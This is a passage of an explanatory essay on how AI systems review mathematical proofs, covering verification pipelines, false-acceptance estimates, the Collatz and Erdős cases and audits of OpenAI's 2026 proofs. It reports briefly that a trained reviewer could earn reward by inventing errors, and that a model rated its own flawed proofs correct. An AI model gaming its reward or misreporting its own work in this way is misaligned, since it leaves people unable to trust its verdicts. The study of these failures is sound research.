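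Part of the problem was that GPT-4 had little room to improve. When 95.5% of answers are correct, even a reviser that fixes every wrong answer lowers accuracy if it also makes more than 4.7% of the correct ones wrong. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that this matters especially for today's reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction because they used the answer key to decide when to stop. With the key, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%, since it never revised a correct answer. Huang and colleagues concluded that models couldn't tell whether their own reasoning was right. In a 2024 paper that Tanveer summarizes, Tyen and colleagues agreed that finding the mistake was the hard part. Models could usually correct a mistake if someone showed them where it was.

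Models can now correct some errors in their reasoning. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and let the models continue. A range of open models corrected the errors, including some with no special training in long reasoning. Developers have since trained models specifically to reason at length and to review proofs, with much better results.

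Revision can still fail. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied five models, including GPT-4.1, as they reviewed their own answers or debated with copies of themselves. Between 53% and 94% of changed answers were wrong, depending on the model and the questions. In five of the eight debate experiments, accuracy changed by at most two percentage points over five rounds. The accuracy of the smallest model, which has a billion parameters, fell from 42% to 33% on school mathematics.

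Nilayam and colleagues infer that more agents or rounds can't improve accuracy as long as most revisions end up wrong. This doesn't follow, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. If each round corrects one wrong answer in ten, replaces the other nine with different wrong answers and leaves correct answers alone, accuracy still rises. In their own data, 84% of GPT-4.1's changed answers on problems from the AIME, a hard American school competition, were wrong, but debate raised its accuracy from 36.7% to 45.2%. Most of that gain came in the first round, and they attribute it to majority voting among the three copies of the model.

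### Five passes in a row at the Olympiad

The 2025 pipeline that Dang and colleagues later criticized is also one of the best early successes of AI review. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, applied it to the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved five of them with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. (The paper gives this as about 85.7%, but five out of six is 83.3%.)

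The model first writes a solution and then tries to improve it, partly because a single call doesn't allow enough reasoning. The same model then reviews the solution step by step. It must classify each objection as a critical error, which breaks the argument, or a justification gap, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete, and it must not try to fix either. After a critical error, it stops checking the steps that depend on it. After a gap, it assumes the step is true and continues, so that it doesn't miss a worse problem later on.

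An optional step then removes mistaken objections. The writer revises the solution, and the review starts again. If the writer disagrees with an objection, it can reword the passage to prevent the misunderstanding. The pipeline accepts a solution only when it passes five reviews in a row. It stops if serious problems persist, and Huang and Yang restart it as often as necessary.

For comparison, the evaluation project MathArena had each model write 32 solutions and choose its best one for human grading. The chosen solutions scored 31.6% for Gemini, 21.4% for Grok and 38.1% for GPT-5. The comparison favors the pipeline, which could keep revising and restarting, but choosing among 32 attempts also uses a lot of computation.

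MathArena later tested the pipeline independently by running the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code's release. The pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have ranked third among the 434 human participants. Gemini alone scored 57.7%, which would have ranked 92nd.

This is compatible with Dang and colleagues' finding that, on their harder problems, passing the check five times was almost no evidence that a solution was correct. Gemini could solve more than half of the university competition problems on its own, so the loop could often find a correct solution. On the harder problems it usually couldn't, and it kept revising until something passed.

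The pipeline failed on one problem at the Olympiad, which was about covering a grid with tiles, and its review did not catch the error. Gemini found an arrangement with 4,048 tiles and tried to prove that no arrangement could use fewer. The attempted proof relied on the false assumption that every tile lies entirely to the left or right of the uncovered squares. A tile can span several rows, so it can be to the left of the uncovered square in one row and to the right of it in another. The other two models also failed on this problem.

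### A second model to check the objections

Huang and Yang relied on careful instructions, whereas Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained a reviewer (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025). They had mathematicians grade AI-written proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had only minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they were fatally flawed. In training, the reviewer received a higher reward the closer its grade was to the mathematician's.

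If a proof deserved 0, the reviewer could still earn full reward by giving it 0 and inventing an error. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the reviews as well, and trained a second model to judge whether a review's objections were real and justified the grade. They multiplied the reviewer's reward by the second model's rating, so a correct grade based on an invented error no longer earned full reward.

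The average rating of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed as accurate as before. However, the second model supplied those ratings, and training had rewarded the reviewer for getting high ratings from it. Some of the increase may therefore reflect objections that had become more convincing to that model.

Using one model to check another raises Hume's question of who checks the second. Shao and colleagues reasonably answer that judging a specific objection is easier than finding a flaw in a whole proof. If so, the second check can be more reliable than the first, as a chain of checks requires. They used this idea to grade new proofs automatically. Each proof was reviewed several times for flaws, and an objection counted only if a majority of second-level checks confirmed it. A proof with no confirmed objections got full marks. This procedure replaced human graders entirely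 in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks its grades agreed well with expert judgment, though Shao and colleagues give no figure.

When Shao and colleagues' model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate reviewer easily found flaws. To correct this leniency, they rewarded the model partly for assessing its own proofs honestly, so it earned a higher reward for admitting an error than for hiding it. In Tanveer's experiment, by contrast, a model reviewing its own work was too harsh, so using one model for both tasks doesn't bias the verdict in a fixed direction.

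#### Sixty-four reviews without an objection

For the hardest problems, the finished model served as both writer and reviewer. It started with 64 proofs and reviewed each one 64 times. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of its reviews, preferably ones that had found problems, and wrote a new version from each proof-review pair. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 of its reviews, up to a limit of 16 rounds.

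Repeated reviews can catch flaws that are hard to see. If each review has a 5% chance of noticing a flaw, a flawed proof passes five reviews 77% of the time but passes 64 reviews only 4% of the time. But if each review wrongly objects to even 1% of correct proofs, 64 reviews would block nearly half of them, which is a good reason to train the reviewer not to invent errors.

The reviews' error rate had to be well below 4% for the result to mean anything, because the search can produce about 8,000 new versions.

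Human experts graded the model's best proofs and found that it had completely solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. The proofs of all fully solved problems had passed all 64 reviews. For the other problems, the model could usually identify the real faults in its own proofs.

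This is the clearest case in which repeated AI review of informal proofs settled on the right verdict. The most important difference from the pipeline that Dang and colleagues tested is that an unsolved problem usually ended with a known fault rather than unanimous approval. However, competition problems have short solutions that experts can grade, and the training proofs came from similar competitions. A reviewer can go wrong in many more ways when checking a research paper that relies on dozens of other papers.

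### Feedback from a program

A program can also supply the objections. In November 2026, Wang, Miltner and Chen asked five models to prove that two computer programs always produce the same result (*Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*). The models had to write their proofs as explicit claims about matching parts of the two programs. A checker tested whether each step followed the rules, and cvc5, an automatic logic solver, tested any claims the model had left unproved.

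One pair of programs draws a row of pixels. The first resets its variables x and y to zero after finishing a pixel, and the second resets them just before starting the next. When Claude Opus 5.5 explained in prose why the programs agree, it said that x and y have the same values in both programs whenever the main loop starts a new pass. This can fail between pixels, and in one run the first program had (0, 0) while the second had (5, 0). The conclusion was still correct, and a reader could easily have missed the gap in the argument. The model's formal version distinguished three cases (before the first pixel, between pixels and after the last), and the checker accepted it. Substituting the claim from the prose version makes the check fail.

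Each of the five models was given 200 pairs of programs, for a total of 1,000 tasks. The first proof was correct on 56.4% of tasks, and this rose to 79.7% with feedback. Every model improved, and Opus 5.5 improved most, from 54.5% to 97.5%. In the feedback version, a model could first correct formatting errors and try to prove claims it had left open. The checker then listed the remaining problems, and the model could rewrite the whole proof up to twice. Wang and colleagues counted the best version. They didn't test models with the same number of extra attempts but no feedback, so some of the gain may come from trying again.

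The published counts imply that correct proofs were lost here too. Of the 436 proofs that failed at first, 303 ended in success. If all 564 initially correct proofs had stayed correct, the total would have been 867, but it was 797, so 70 tasks that began with a correct proof ended without one. These losses probably happened when models filled in open claims, because the program checks those additions only after the model has inserted them. In terms of the revision model, the whole process repaired 69% of failures and spoiled 12% of successes.

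A loop with a mechanical checker could avoid those losses by keeping the first proof that passes. This is possible only because the checker's approval can be trusted. Wang and colleagues continued past that point because they wanted the models to prove more of the argument themselves and leave less to the solver.

The solver follows loops for only a limited number of steps, so it can miss a difference that appears later. It is still stricter than the models. When Wang and colleagues asked the models to judge individual claims from their own proofs, the models accepted 27 of the 411 claims that the solver had refuted.

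Mechanical feedback also helps less when a model still makes the final decision. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) tested models that translate logic problems into programs for a solver. Letting them revise raised average accuracy from 54.6% to 78.0%. But the solver can detect only that a program doesn't run or has no solution, not that it misrepresents the question. A model had to judge that, and when DeepSeek V3 did, more than a third of the answers it approved were wrong.

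## A false Collatz lemma and other errors that passed AI review

Open research has no known answers to check against, so a flawed proof that every reviewer accepts looks like a correct one until someone finds the flaw. A 2026 project on the Collatz conjecture contained such a flaw, and the project's author documented how two AI models and some early readers missed it.

### Bursts and gaps

The Collatz conjecture concerns a rule that halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. According to the conjecture, repeatedly applying this rule to any positive whole number always leads to 1. Lothar Collatz posed the problem in 1937, and computers have confirmed the conjecture for every starting number up to 2⁶⁸.

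Chang (2026), in *Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human–LLM Collaboration*, directed the models GPT and Claude in a search for structure in these sequences. The project follows only the odd numbers. An odd number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 leads to a larger odd number, about 1.5 times its size. One that leaves a remainder of 1 leads to a smaller odd number, except that 1 leads back to itself. A burst is an unbroken run of numbers of the first kind, and a gap is an unbroken run of the second kind. Starting from 27, for example, the odd numbers are

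27 → 41 → 31 → 47 → 71 → 107 → 161 → 121 → 91 and so on.

The burst 27 is followed by the gap 41, then the burst 31, 47, 71, 107, then the gap 161, 121. A new burst starts at 91.

If the remainders behaved like random numbers, bursts and gaps would both last two steps on average. Two rises multiply a number by about 9/4, and two typical falls multiply it by about 9/64, so a burst and a gap together would shrink it to roughly a third of its size. This makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it, because some sequence might keep rising more often than it would by chance.

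### A proof of one case out of four

An early version of the paper included a "Gap Lemma" claiming that no gap has length exactly 2. This is false, since 161 and 121 form such a gap in the sequence starting from 27. The lemma would have reduced the Collatz conjecture to a single unproved assumption, about how evenly each sequence spreads over the possible remainders. Without the lemma, the argument also needed an assumption about rare, extreme stretches of a sequence.

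The last number in a burst always leaves a remainder of 3, 11, 19 or 27 when divided by 32, and Claude's proof was correct when the remainder is 27. The number is then 32r + 27 for some whole number r. Tripling it, adding 1 and halving gives 48r + 41, which belongs to a gap. Tripling that and adding 1 gives 144r + 124, or 4 × (36r + 31). The next odd number is therefore 36r + 31, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 and so starts a new burst, making the gap's length 1.

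The first gap in the example, after 27, fits this argument, but Claude applied the conclusion to every burst. If the remainder is 11, the same steps lead from 32r + 11 to 48r + 17 and then to 36r + 13, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so the gap continues. This happens after 107, which is 32 × 3 + 11. With remainders of 3 and 19, the gap only sometimes has length 1. Chang found that about 19% of gaps in typical sequences have length 2.

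### Checking the algebra but not the scope

The lemma passed several rounds of AI proofreading, checks by a second model and the first peer feedback. When asked to "verify the Gap Lemma", both models checked the algebra, which was correct for the case it covered. Neither checked whether there were other cases, so the second model missed the same error as the first. In later rounds the models treated the lemma as established and built further arguments on it. The project's computer test also covered only the case in the proof and never counted the gap lengths in actual sequences.

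Chang found the error by rereading the whole argument and asking whether every burst has to end the way the proof assumed. A quick computer search then found counterexamples. Chang removed the lemma, made the results that relied on it conditional, and rewrote the title and abstract to describe the work as exploratory.

Chang recommends telling reviewers to question whether a claim covers all cases. This is plausible but untested. Chang doesn't report giving the same draft back to the models with a better question, so we don't know whether they would have found the missing cases. Chang also recommends that computer tests try to refute a claim instead of confirming the cases its proof already handles. This has strong support, because listing a few gaps would have exposed this error immediately.

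The models caught seven of the eight real errors in the project's error log, a better record than this one episode suggests. GPT caught four of Claude's errors, while Claude caught one of GPT's and two of its own. The models were good at noticing that a number didn't fit or that Claude had confused two quantities. But the log can include only errors that somebody noticed.

The corrected paper still contains at least one slip. The lemma that replaced the false one uses "gap" for the rising numbers, which the paper defines as a "burst". This doesn't change the estimate of how fast numbers shrink, because gaps and bursts both have an average length of 2 in the random model.

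### 212 answers to Erdős problems

Estimating how often flawed proofs pass takes more than a single case, and a Google study gives a count for a much larger set. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 run of Google's research agent Aletheia on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open. The agent's own AI reviewer filtered the answers, and people graded those that passed.

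| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Answers that passed the AI reviewer | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly grade | 200 |
| Correct under some reading of the problem | 63 |
| Correct for the problem Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions | 4 |

Of the 200 answers that had passed the AI reviewer and that people could grade, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 (25%) were correct only for a reading Erdős hadn't intended, which often made the problem trivial. In total, 93.5% were useless as solutions. For nine of the 13 good ones, people or Aletheia found a solution already in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* points out that 13 out of 700 is therefore not a success rate for proving open problems.

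Many of the misreadings arose because Aletheia hadn't received the website's definitions. Even a small difference in a definition can change the problem. Suppose a problem asks whether every large whole number is a sum of different members of some set. If a reader allows the same member to be used more than once, any set that contains 1 works, because every whole number is a sum of ones. A reviewer who misreads the problem in the same way will find nothing wrong with this answer.

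Problem 75 was harder to get right. Aletheia solved a nontrivial problem exactly as Erdős had written it in a paper, but outside experts realized that his wording was flawed. Writing the proof in Lean wouldn't have helped, because Lean's kernel only checks that a proof establishes the statement it is given. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe an earlier search that settled nine of 353 formal statements taken from Erdős problems. The nine statements came from seven problems, and the search unambiguously resolved only four of those problems. For one of the others, the answer depended on which kind of density "density" meant.

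### Newer systems and harder problems

QED's reviewer has the best later record of any AI reviewer of informal proofs. An and colleagues had experts check the 17 proofs it accepted, and all of them held up. That is far better than Aletheia's 13 out of 200, but the two reviewers had different jobs. Aletheia's reviewer was meant to cut 700 problems to a number that a small team could grade, and it passed an answer to 30% of them. QED's reviewer accepted only 8% of the proofs it read, and they came from projects proposed by experts who could explain what they meant. QED also used a newer model.

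Adamczewski and Bloom avoid doubtful approvals by accepting only Lean proofs. For their benchmark, Bloom selected 68 open Erdős problems whose solutions would each deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model has 72 hours and $300 to prove or disprove each statement. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

This doesn't mean models had stopped improving since the Google study. Feng and colleagues describe the problems Aletheia solved as low-hanging fruit, some at the level of student exercises, whereas the benchmark deliberately excludes easy problems. The benchmark also underrates models that find a correct argument but can't write it in Lean. Outside the benchmark, AI had already solved three famous Erdős problems, including the unit distance conjecture, which Adamczewski and Bloom call "a watershed moment". Many other claims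 are less certain. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists a number of Erdős problems among those that AI-assisted papers claim to have settled, but it doesn't present the list as a count of solved problems.

### How to estimate a false acceptance rate

In the Google study, 68.5% of the answers that passed review were flawed. This differs from the false acceptance rate, which is the share of flawed answers that passed. Calculating that rate also requires the number of flawed answers the reviewer rejected, and nobody graded the rejected answers.

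The study allows a rough bound on the share of flawed answers that passed review. If each of the 488 problems without a passed answer ended with one flawed answer, then 137 of 625 clearly flawed answers passed, or 22%. The rate was higher if some of the rejected answers were correct. But *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes Aletheia as an agent that also revises its proofs. Its reviewer may have rejected many drafts for each problem, so the rate per draft could be much lower.

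Experts can get a better estimate by checking a modest number of proofs, as long as they include some that were rejected. Suppose a reviewer passes 200 of 1,000 proofs and rejects the other 800. Experts have time to read 100, so they pick 50 at random from each group.

| | Passed by the reviewer | Rejected by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs in the group | 200 | 800 |
| Proofs the experts read | 50 | 50 |
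| Flawed proofs they find | 20 | 45 |
| Estimated flawed proofs in the group | 80 | 720 |

The estimated false acceptance rate is 80 out of 800, or 10%. Because the samples are small, the true rate could easily be from about 7% to 13%. The reviewer also probably rejected 80 of the 200 correct proofs. If the experts had read only the proofs that passed, they would know that 40% of those were flawed, but not whether the reviewer had stopped hundreds of other flawed proofs or hardly any.

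#### What a flawed proof costs the experts

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, use the two error rates to calculate how much work a reviewer leaves for people. Let p be the share of all proofs that are correct, A the share of flawed proofs that pass, and R the share of correct proofs that the reviewer rejects. For every correct proof they find, experts have to read on average

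1 + (1 − p)A / (p(1 − R))

proofs. In the example, p is 20%, A is 10% and R is 40%, which gives 1.67. This matches the 200 passed proofs, of which about 120 are correct. If only 2% of the proofs had been correct, the same reviewer would have left the experts with about nine to read for each correct one. In the Google study, people had to deal with about 16 answers for each one that solved the intended problem.

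Correct solutions to hard problems are rare, so Nie and colleagues limit how many of them a reviewer may reject, then try to catch as many flawed ones as possible. Their system, OSVerify, separates finding errors from judging them. It splits the proof into pieces, and separate model calls search the whole proof and each piece for possible errors. Further calls vote 16 times on whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The proof's score is the highest number of votes confirming any one error.

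#### A threshold from 100 correct proofs

To decide how many votes should lead to rejection, Nie and colleagues ran the system on 100 correct solutions to Putnam competition problems. They wanted to be 90% confident that it would reject no more than 5% of correct proofs. A system that rejects 5% of correct proofs has about a 4% chance of rejecting at most one in a sample of 100, and about a 12% chance of rejecting at most two. They could therefore allow at most one rejection among the 100, so they required all 16 votes to agree that an error was serious before the system rejected a proof.

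They then tried the rule on solutions to other Putnam problems. It rejected 2 of 50 correct solutions and accepted 13 of 58 flawed ones, a false acceptance rate of 22%. With so few flawed solutions, the true rate could be as low as 13% or as high as 35%.

The same model did far worse when it voted 16 times on each whole solution. At least two of the 100 correct solutions got 16 votes for rejection, so the only threshold that met the limit was one that never rejected anything, which would have passed all 58 flawed solutions. Nie and colleagues deliberately chose a weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate problems beyond a reviewer's ability. The result still shows that unanimous votes from one model can be wrong about correct proofs as well as flawed ones.

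Showing that a reviewer rarely accepts flawed proofs takes many tests. If it accepts none of 60 flawed proofs, its true rate of false acceptance could still be 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 flawed proofs with no false acceptances. The test proofs also have to resemble the ones the reviewer will see in practice. Flaws may be harder to find in a proof that has been revised many times than in a first draft.

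#### More votes, the same blind spots

In another test, Nie and colleagues increased the number of votes on each whole solution from 16 to 64. They allowed the model to reject at most 5% of correct solutions. The share of flawed Putnam solutions it caught fell from 41.4% to 39.7%, and the share for the First Proof problems stayed at 35.6%. Extra votes only give a more precise estimate of how often the model votes against a proof.

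Splitting up the search helped more. With the same limit on rejected correct proofs, OSVerify caught about 70% of the flawed Putnam solutions and 58% of the flawed First Proof solutions, which are research-level. The error rate on competition problems can therefore be much lower than the rate on research proofs.

These rates also depend on experts having labeled the proofs correctly. Expert annotators had marked 42 solutions in one test set as valid, but Nie and colleagues rechecked them and relabeled five as invalid. One of the five included the false claim that if a rectangle is cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, then the pieces must be parallel strips. Cutting a square into a top and a bottom half, and then cutting only the bottom half vertically, gives a counterexample. Under the original labels, a reviewer that rightly rejected all five would have appeared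 to reject 12% of the correct solutions.

Experts sometimes can't agree on how to label an answer. In the Google study, five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first answer to problem 1051. One step appealed to "standard comparison theorems", which four of them accepted as standard and the fifth thought wasn't rigorous enough. They still disagreed after discussing it, so Feng and colleagues used an answer from another run in their paper.

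#### A mistake that survived twelve rounds

Stronger models also miss errors. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify with leading commercial models on 11 OpenAI preprints and found that each contained nontrivial mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions held after revision. OSVerify also found a mistake in a paper that proves the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. People and 12 rounds of AI review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed the mistake.

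If each round had had an independent 20% chance of finding the mistake, all 12 would have missed it only about 7% of the time. So the chance per round was probably lower than 20%, or the reviewers tended to miss the same mistakes. But Nie and colleagues chose to report this case because the earlier reviews had failed, and they don't say how many other mistakes those 12 rounds had caught.

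## Mistaken objections in the reviews of OpenAI's ten proofs

Reviewers also report errors that are not there. In the best-documented case, two human reviewers, aided by AI, found what looked like a serious error in a proof by an OpenAI model. They supported their objection with a valid counterexample, but the error was only in their copy of the text.

### Ten results and eighteen reports

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published ten results on long-standing open problems, in subjects ranging from sphere packing to quantum games. According to *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an unreleased version of OpenAI's Astra model found the arguments, using about $2,000 of tokens. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which also wrote Lean versions. OpenAI credited the model with the mathematics but took responsibility for its correctness.

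By August 27, reviewers had written 18 reports on the ten chapters, and at least two chapters had only one report. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) organized the project, wrote the Chapter 6 report *Auditing an AI-Generated Mathematical Proof*, and then summarized all the reports in an audit. They acknowledge that they are not independent of the reports they summarize, and they warn against counting the 18 reports as 18 independent reviewers. The audit compares the reviewers' findings but does not reconstruct the proofs. Some reviewers used AI, and so did Sienicki and Sienicki when they wrote and checked the audit.

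Within these limits, the audit found no confirmed error in any of the ten main results. Other complaints were about credit. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the mathematician Stephen Miller objects that the sphere-packing proof presents an argument from a 2016 paper he co-wrote as original. That would be a serious fault in a paper, but it doesn't make the proof wrong.

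### An overbar lost in a PDF

Chapter 6 is about games in which a referee sends one question to each of two players, who can't talk to each other, and decides from their answers whether they win. The players may share an entangled quantum state, which can help them coordinate. The question is how likely they are to win all of n rounds played at once if their best chance of winning a single round is 1 − ε.

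The players can do better than (1 − ε)ⁿ by arranging to win or lose the rounds together. In one game, Alice and Bob each receive a random bit, 0 or 1. They win if they both name the same player and the same bit, and that player really received that bit. Without entanglement, they can win a single round at most half the time, but they can win two simultaneous rounds half the time too. They both name Alice in round 1 and Bob in round 2. In both rounds, Alice answers with the bit she received in round 1, and Bob answers with the bit he received in round 2. If those two bits are equal, they win both rounds.

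In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved that the chance of winning every round still tends to zero, but with a bound that shrinks slowly. Chapter 6 answers the question of whether the chance decays exponentially, which Yuen calls a favorite open problem in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026).

One lemma in Chapter 6 looks for a small set D of rounds with a useful property. If the players win every round in D, their average chance of losing one of the other rounds is at most some small number δ. The proof builds D one round at a time. Write Wᵢ for winning round i, W̄ᵢ for losing it, and W_D for winning every round in D. The proof keeps adding rounds as long as

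1/(n − |D|) × Σ P(W̄ᵢ | W_D) > δ,

where the sum runs over the n − |D| rounds outside D. The left side is the average chance of losing one of those rounds. If the average is above δ, some round must have a chance of losing above δ, and the proof adds that round to D. Each addition multiplies the probability of W_D by less than 1 − δ. That probability can never fall below the chance of winning all n rounds, so unless that chance is extremely small, the process stops while D is still small.

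Sienicki and Sienicki worked from text that software had extracted from the PDF, and the software had dropped the bar. They read the condition as

1/(n − |D|) × Σ P(Wᵢ | W_D) > δ.

Now the left side is the average chance of winning, and a high chance of winning is no reason to expect a round that the players are likely to lose. To show this, they took two rounds that the players always win or lose together, with a 95% chance of winning, and set δ to 0.1. The average chance of winning is 0.95, so under the damaged condition the proof must continue and add a round with a chance of losing above 0.1. No such round exists, because the chance of losing is 0.05 in both. With the bar restored, the left side is the average chance of losing, 0.05, and the process correctly stops before adding anything.

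Sienicki and Sienicki withdrew the objection in a revision dated August 25, after going back to the typeset page. They also proved the lemma from scratch and checked several later steps. For instance, they confirmed that the proof's division by the probability of W_D, which may be tiny, doesn't ruin the final bound. They don't claim to have checked the whole chapter.

The damaged text did contain a clue that the bar was missing, because the line after the condition selects a round by its chance of losing, and the argument makes sense only with the bar. OpenAI had also released a Lean proof of the chapter's main theorem. That was some reason to doubt the objection, although a formal proof can be correct even when the prose version has a mistake.

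#### Why a second opinion might have agreed

More reviewers reading the same extracted text could easily have confirmed the mistaken objection, because the formula they saw really was inconsistent with the next line, and better reviewers would have been more likely to notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 10,000 lemmas contain a real error and that text extraction makes another 200 look wrong. Ten perfect reviewers who see only the extracted text will object unanimously to all 300 and be wrong about 200 of them, even if the reviewers come from ten different companies, because they all read the same faulty text. One person with the original PDF could identify those 200 as extraction errors.

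An objection was supposed to be more useful than a vote because someone can check the step it points to. Here the counterexample would have passed that check, because it was valid against the condition as misquoted. A system like Stellar Colosseum, where one concrete fatal defect is enough for rejection, might have rejected a correct proof, and in a review loop the writer might have replaced the correct condition with a wrong one. Reviewers therefore also have to check that an objection quotes the proof correctly. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend looking at the typeset page whenever an objection depends on a mark that extraction can lose, such as a bar, a prime or an inequality sign.

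### No error found in Chapter 8, but no agreement either

Chapter 8 proves Ehrhart's volume conjecture. The conjecture gives the largest possible volume, in every dimension, of a convex body (a shape without dents or holes) whose center of mass is its only interior point with whole-number coordinates. In the plane, the square with corners (±1, ±1) qualifies and has area 4. The triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2) also qualifies, and its area of 4.5 is the largest possible.

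Two reviewers found no error in the proof but disagreed about whether a reader could verify it as written. This chapter is the audit's first priority for further checking, especially certain steps in analysis, the branch of mathematics that deals with limits.

Analysis offers many chances for this kind of disagreement. For example (not from Chapter 8), take a rectangle of height k and width 1/k, standing on the x-axis just to the right of zero. Its area is 1 for every k. But as k grows, the rectangle narrows, and any fixed point to the right of zero eventually lies outside it, so the limit has area 0. A proof that assumes the area stays the same in the limit would be wrong here, though the same step is valid in many other situations. One expert may see at a glance that the conditions for the step hold, while another wants the reason written out.

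If the reviewers had only given scores, such as 1 for a proof that can be verified and 0 for one that can't, the average would have been 0.5. A reader could take that to mean the proof had an even chance of being wrong, which neither reviewer concluded. The same average could also come from one reviewer finding a fatal error that the other missed.

The audit instead sorts outcomes into four categories. The table uses made-up examples to show how they might apply to a proof that divides by some quantity.

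| Category | Example | What has to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed error | The quantity is zero in a case that the proof has to cover | Someone repairs the proof or withdraws it |
| Unresolved gap | Nobody has shown that the quantity is never zero | Someone proves it or finds a case where it is zero |
| Expository omission | The quantity is x² + 1, which is never zero for a real number x, but the proof doesn't mention this | The writer adds a sentence |
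| Incomplete verification | The reviewer hasn't checked the division | Someone checks it |

With these categories, both reports on Chapter 8 can be accepted. The chapter has no confirmed error, but its verification is incomplete at particular steps. A third reviewer can then work through those steps rather than cast a deciding vote. The objection to Chapter 6 should not have counted as a confirmed error until somebody had compared it with the original page.

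Reviewers still have to decide which category applies, and gaps are hard to tell from omissions, as mathematicians found when they disagreed over Aletheia's answer to Erdős problem 1051. Mistaking a gap for an omission is the more dangerous error, and GPT-5.5 Pro made it on First Proof's problem 8.

Poor writing makes the decision harder. Yuen presumes that Chapter 6 is correct because of the Lean proof, but complains that it explains routine setup at length and then introduces its crucial construction as if it were obvious. Yuen would normally suspect that writing like this concealed something.

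### What later results add

Later research can also raise confidence in a proof, but how much depends on what it takes from the original.

Chapter 7 has the strongest support of this kind. It concerns lattices, which are regular, possibly skewed grids of points in n dimensions. The closest vector problem is to find the lattice point nearest to a given target. OpenAI's model proved that it is NP-hard even to find a lattice point at most n^(1/400) times as far from the target as the nearest one. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would give efficient methods for a huge range of other problems that most researchers believe have none. The factor is tiny, reaching 2 only when n is 2⁴⁰⁰, but earlier proofs had not reached any fixed power of n.

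In *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, Peikert, an expert on lattices, says that the result has held up and that its method is unlike anything he had seen. He also says that a model improved the exponent from 1/400 to 1/28 just by choosing better numbers in the same proof. In mid-August, Zhao Song's *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector Within n^(1/8−ε) and Binary Nearest Codeword* (2026) reached every exponent below 1/8, and a later version, *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector within n^(1/2−ε) and Binary Nearest Codeword*, reached every exponent below 1/2.

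Song's theorem implies OpenAI's. A method that finds a point within the smaller factor also finds one within the larger factor, so if the larger factor is hard to achieve, the smaller one is too. The mid-August paper keeps OpenAI's construction but gives a full proof, with better estimates for the two most wasteful steps. Anyone who has checked that proof can accept OpenAI's result without relying on OpenAI's proof.

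Song worked with an AI model, which contributed both improvements and an objection. For a related problem about error-correcting codes, they had reached every exponent below 1/4 when Song tried a construction meant to give 1/3, and the AI found a counterexample to it. As with the missing bar, the exact scope of the objection mattered. The counterexample ruled out that construction but not the goal of 1/3, because Song's later version reaches every exponent below 1.

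*Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three* (2026) similarly strengthens the main theorem of Chapter 6. OpenAI's bound on the chance of winning all n rounds is

exp(−c ε¹³n/(ε + ℓ)),

where c is a constant and ℓ is the logarithm of the number of possible pairs of answers. The new paper replaces ε¹³ with ε³. The 13 comes from a step that turns a strategy for many rounds into a strategy for one. This step reduces the chance of winning by about η^(1/12), where η measures the cost of assuming that the players have won the rounds in D. To contradict the assumed best chance of 1 − ε, the loss has to stay below ε, so η has to be below about ε¹², and the way η depends on the decay rate adds one more factor of ε. Reducing the loss to η^(1/4) would give ε⁵, and a sharper estimate for strategies that nearly always win gives ε³.

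This theorem is stronger than OpenAI's, but it is not an independent check because its proof assumes three results from Chapter 6, including the lemma with the disputed bar. If that lemma had been false, both proofs would have failed, as did the arguments that rested on the Gap Lemma in Chang's Collatz project.

Reusing a method is better evidence than citing its conclusion, because it usually means going through the argument again under new conditions, which may expose a hidden mistake. According to the audit, other mathematicians have reused the method of Chapter 3, which constructs a group that simpler groups can't approximate in a certain way. For Chapter 8, a follow-up paper studies which shapes reach the maximum volume, but this need not test the proof that the maximum is right. MathWorld, an online reference work, already lists the theorem from Chapter 6 as proved, which shows that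 people know about the result but not that they have checked it.

### Three false objections about Euclid

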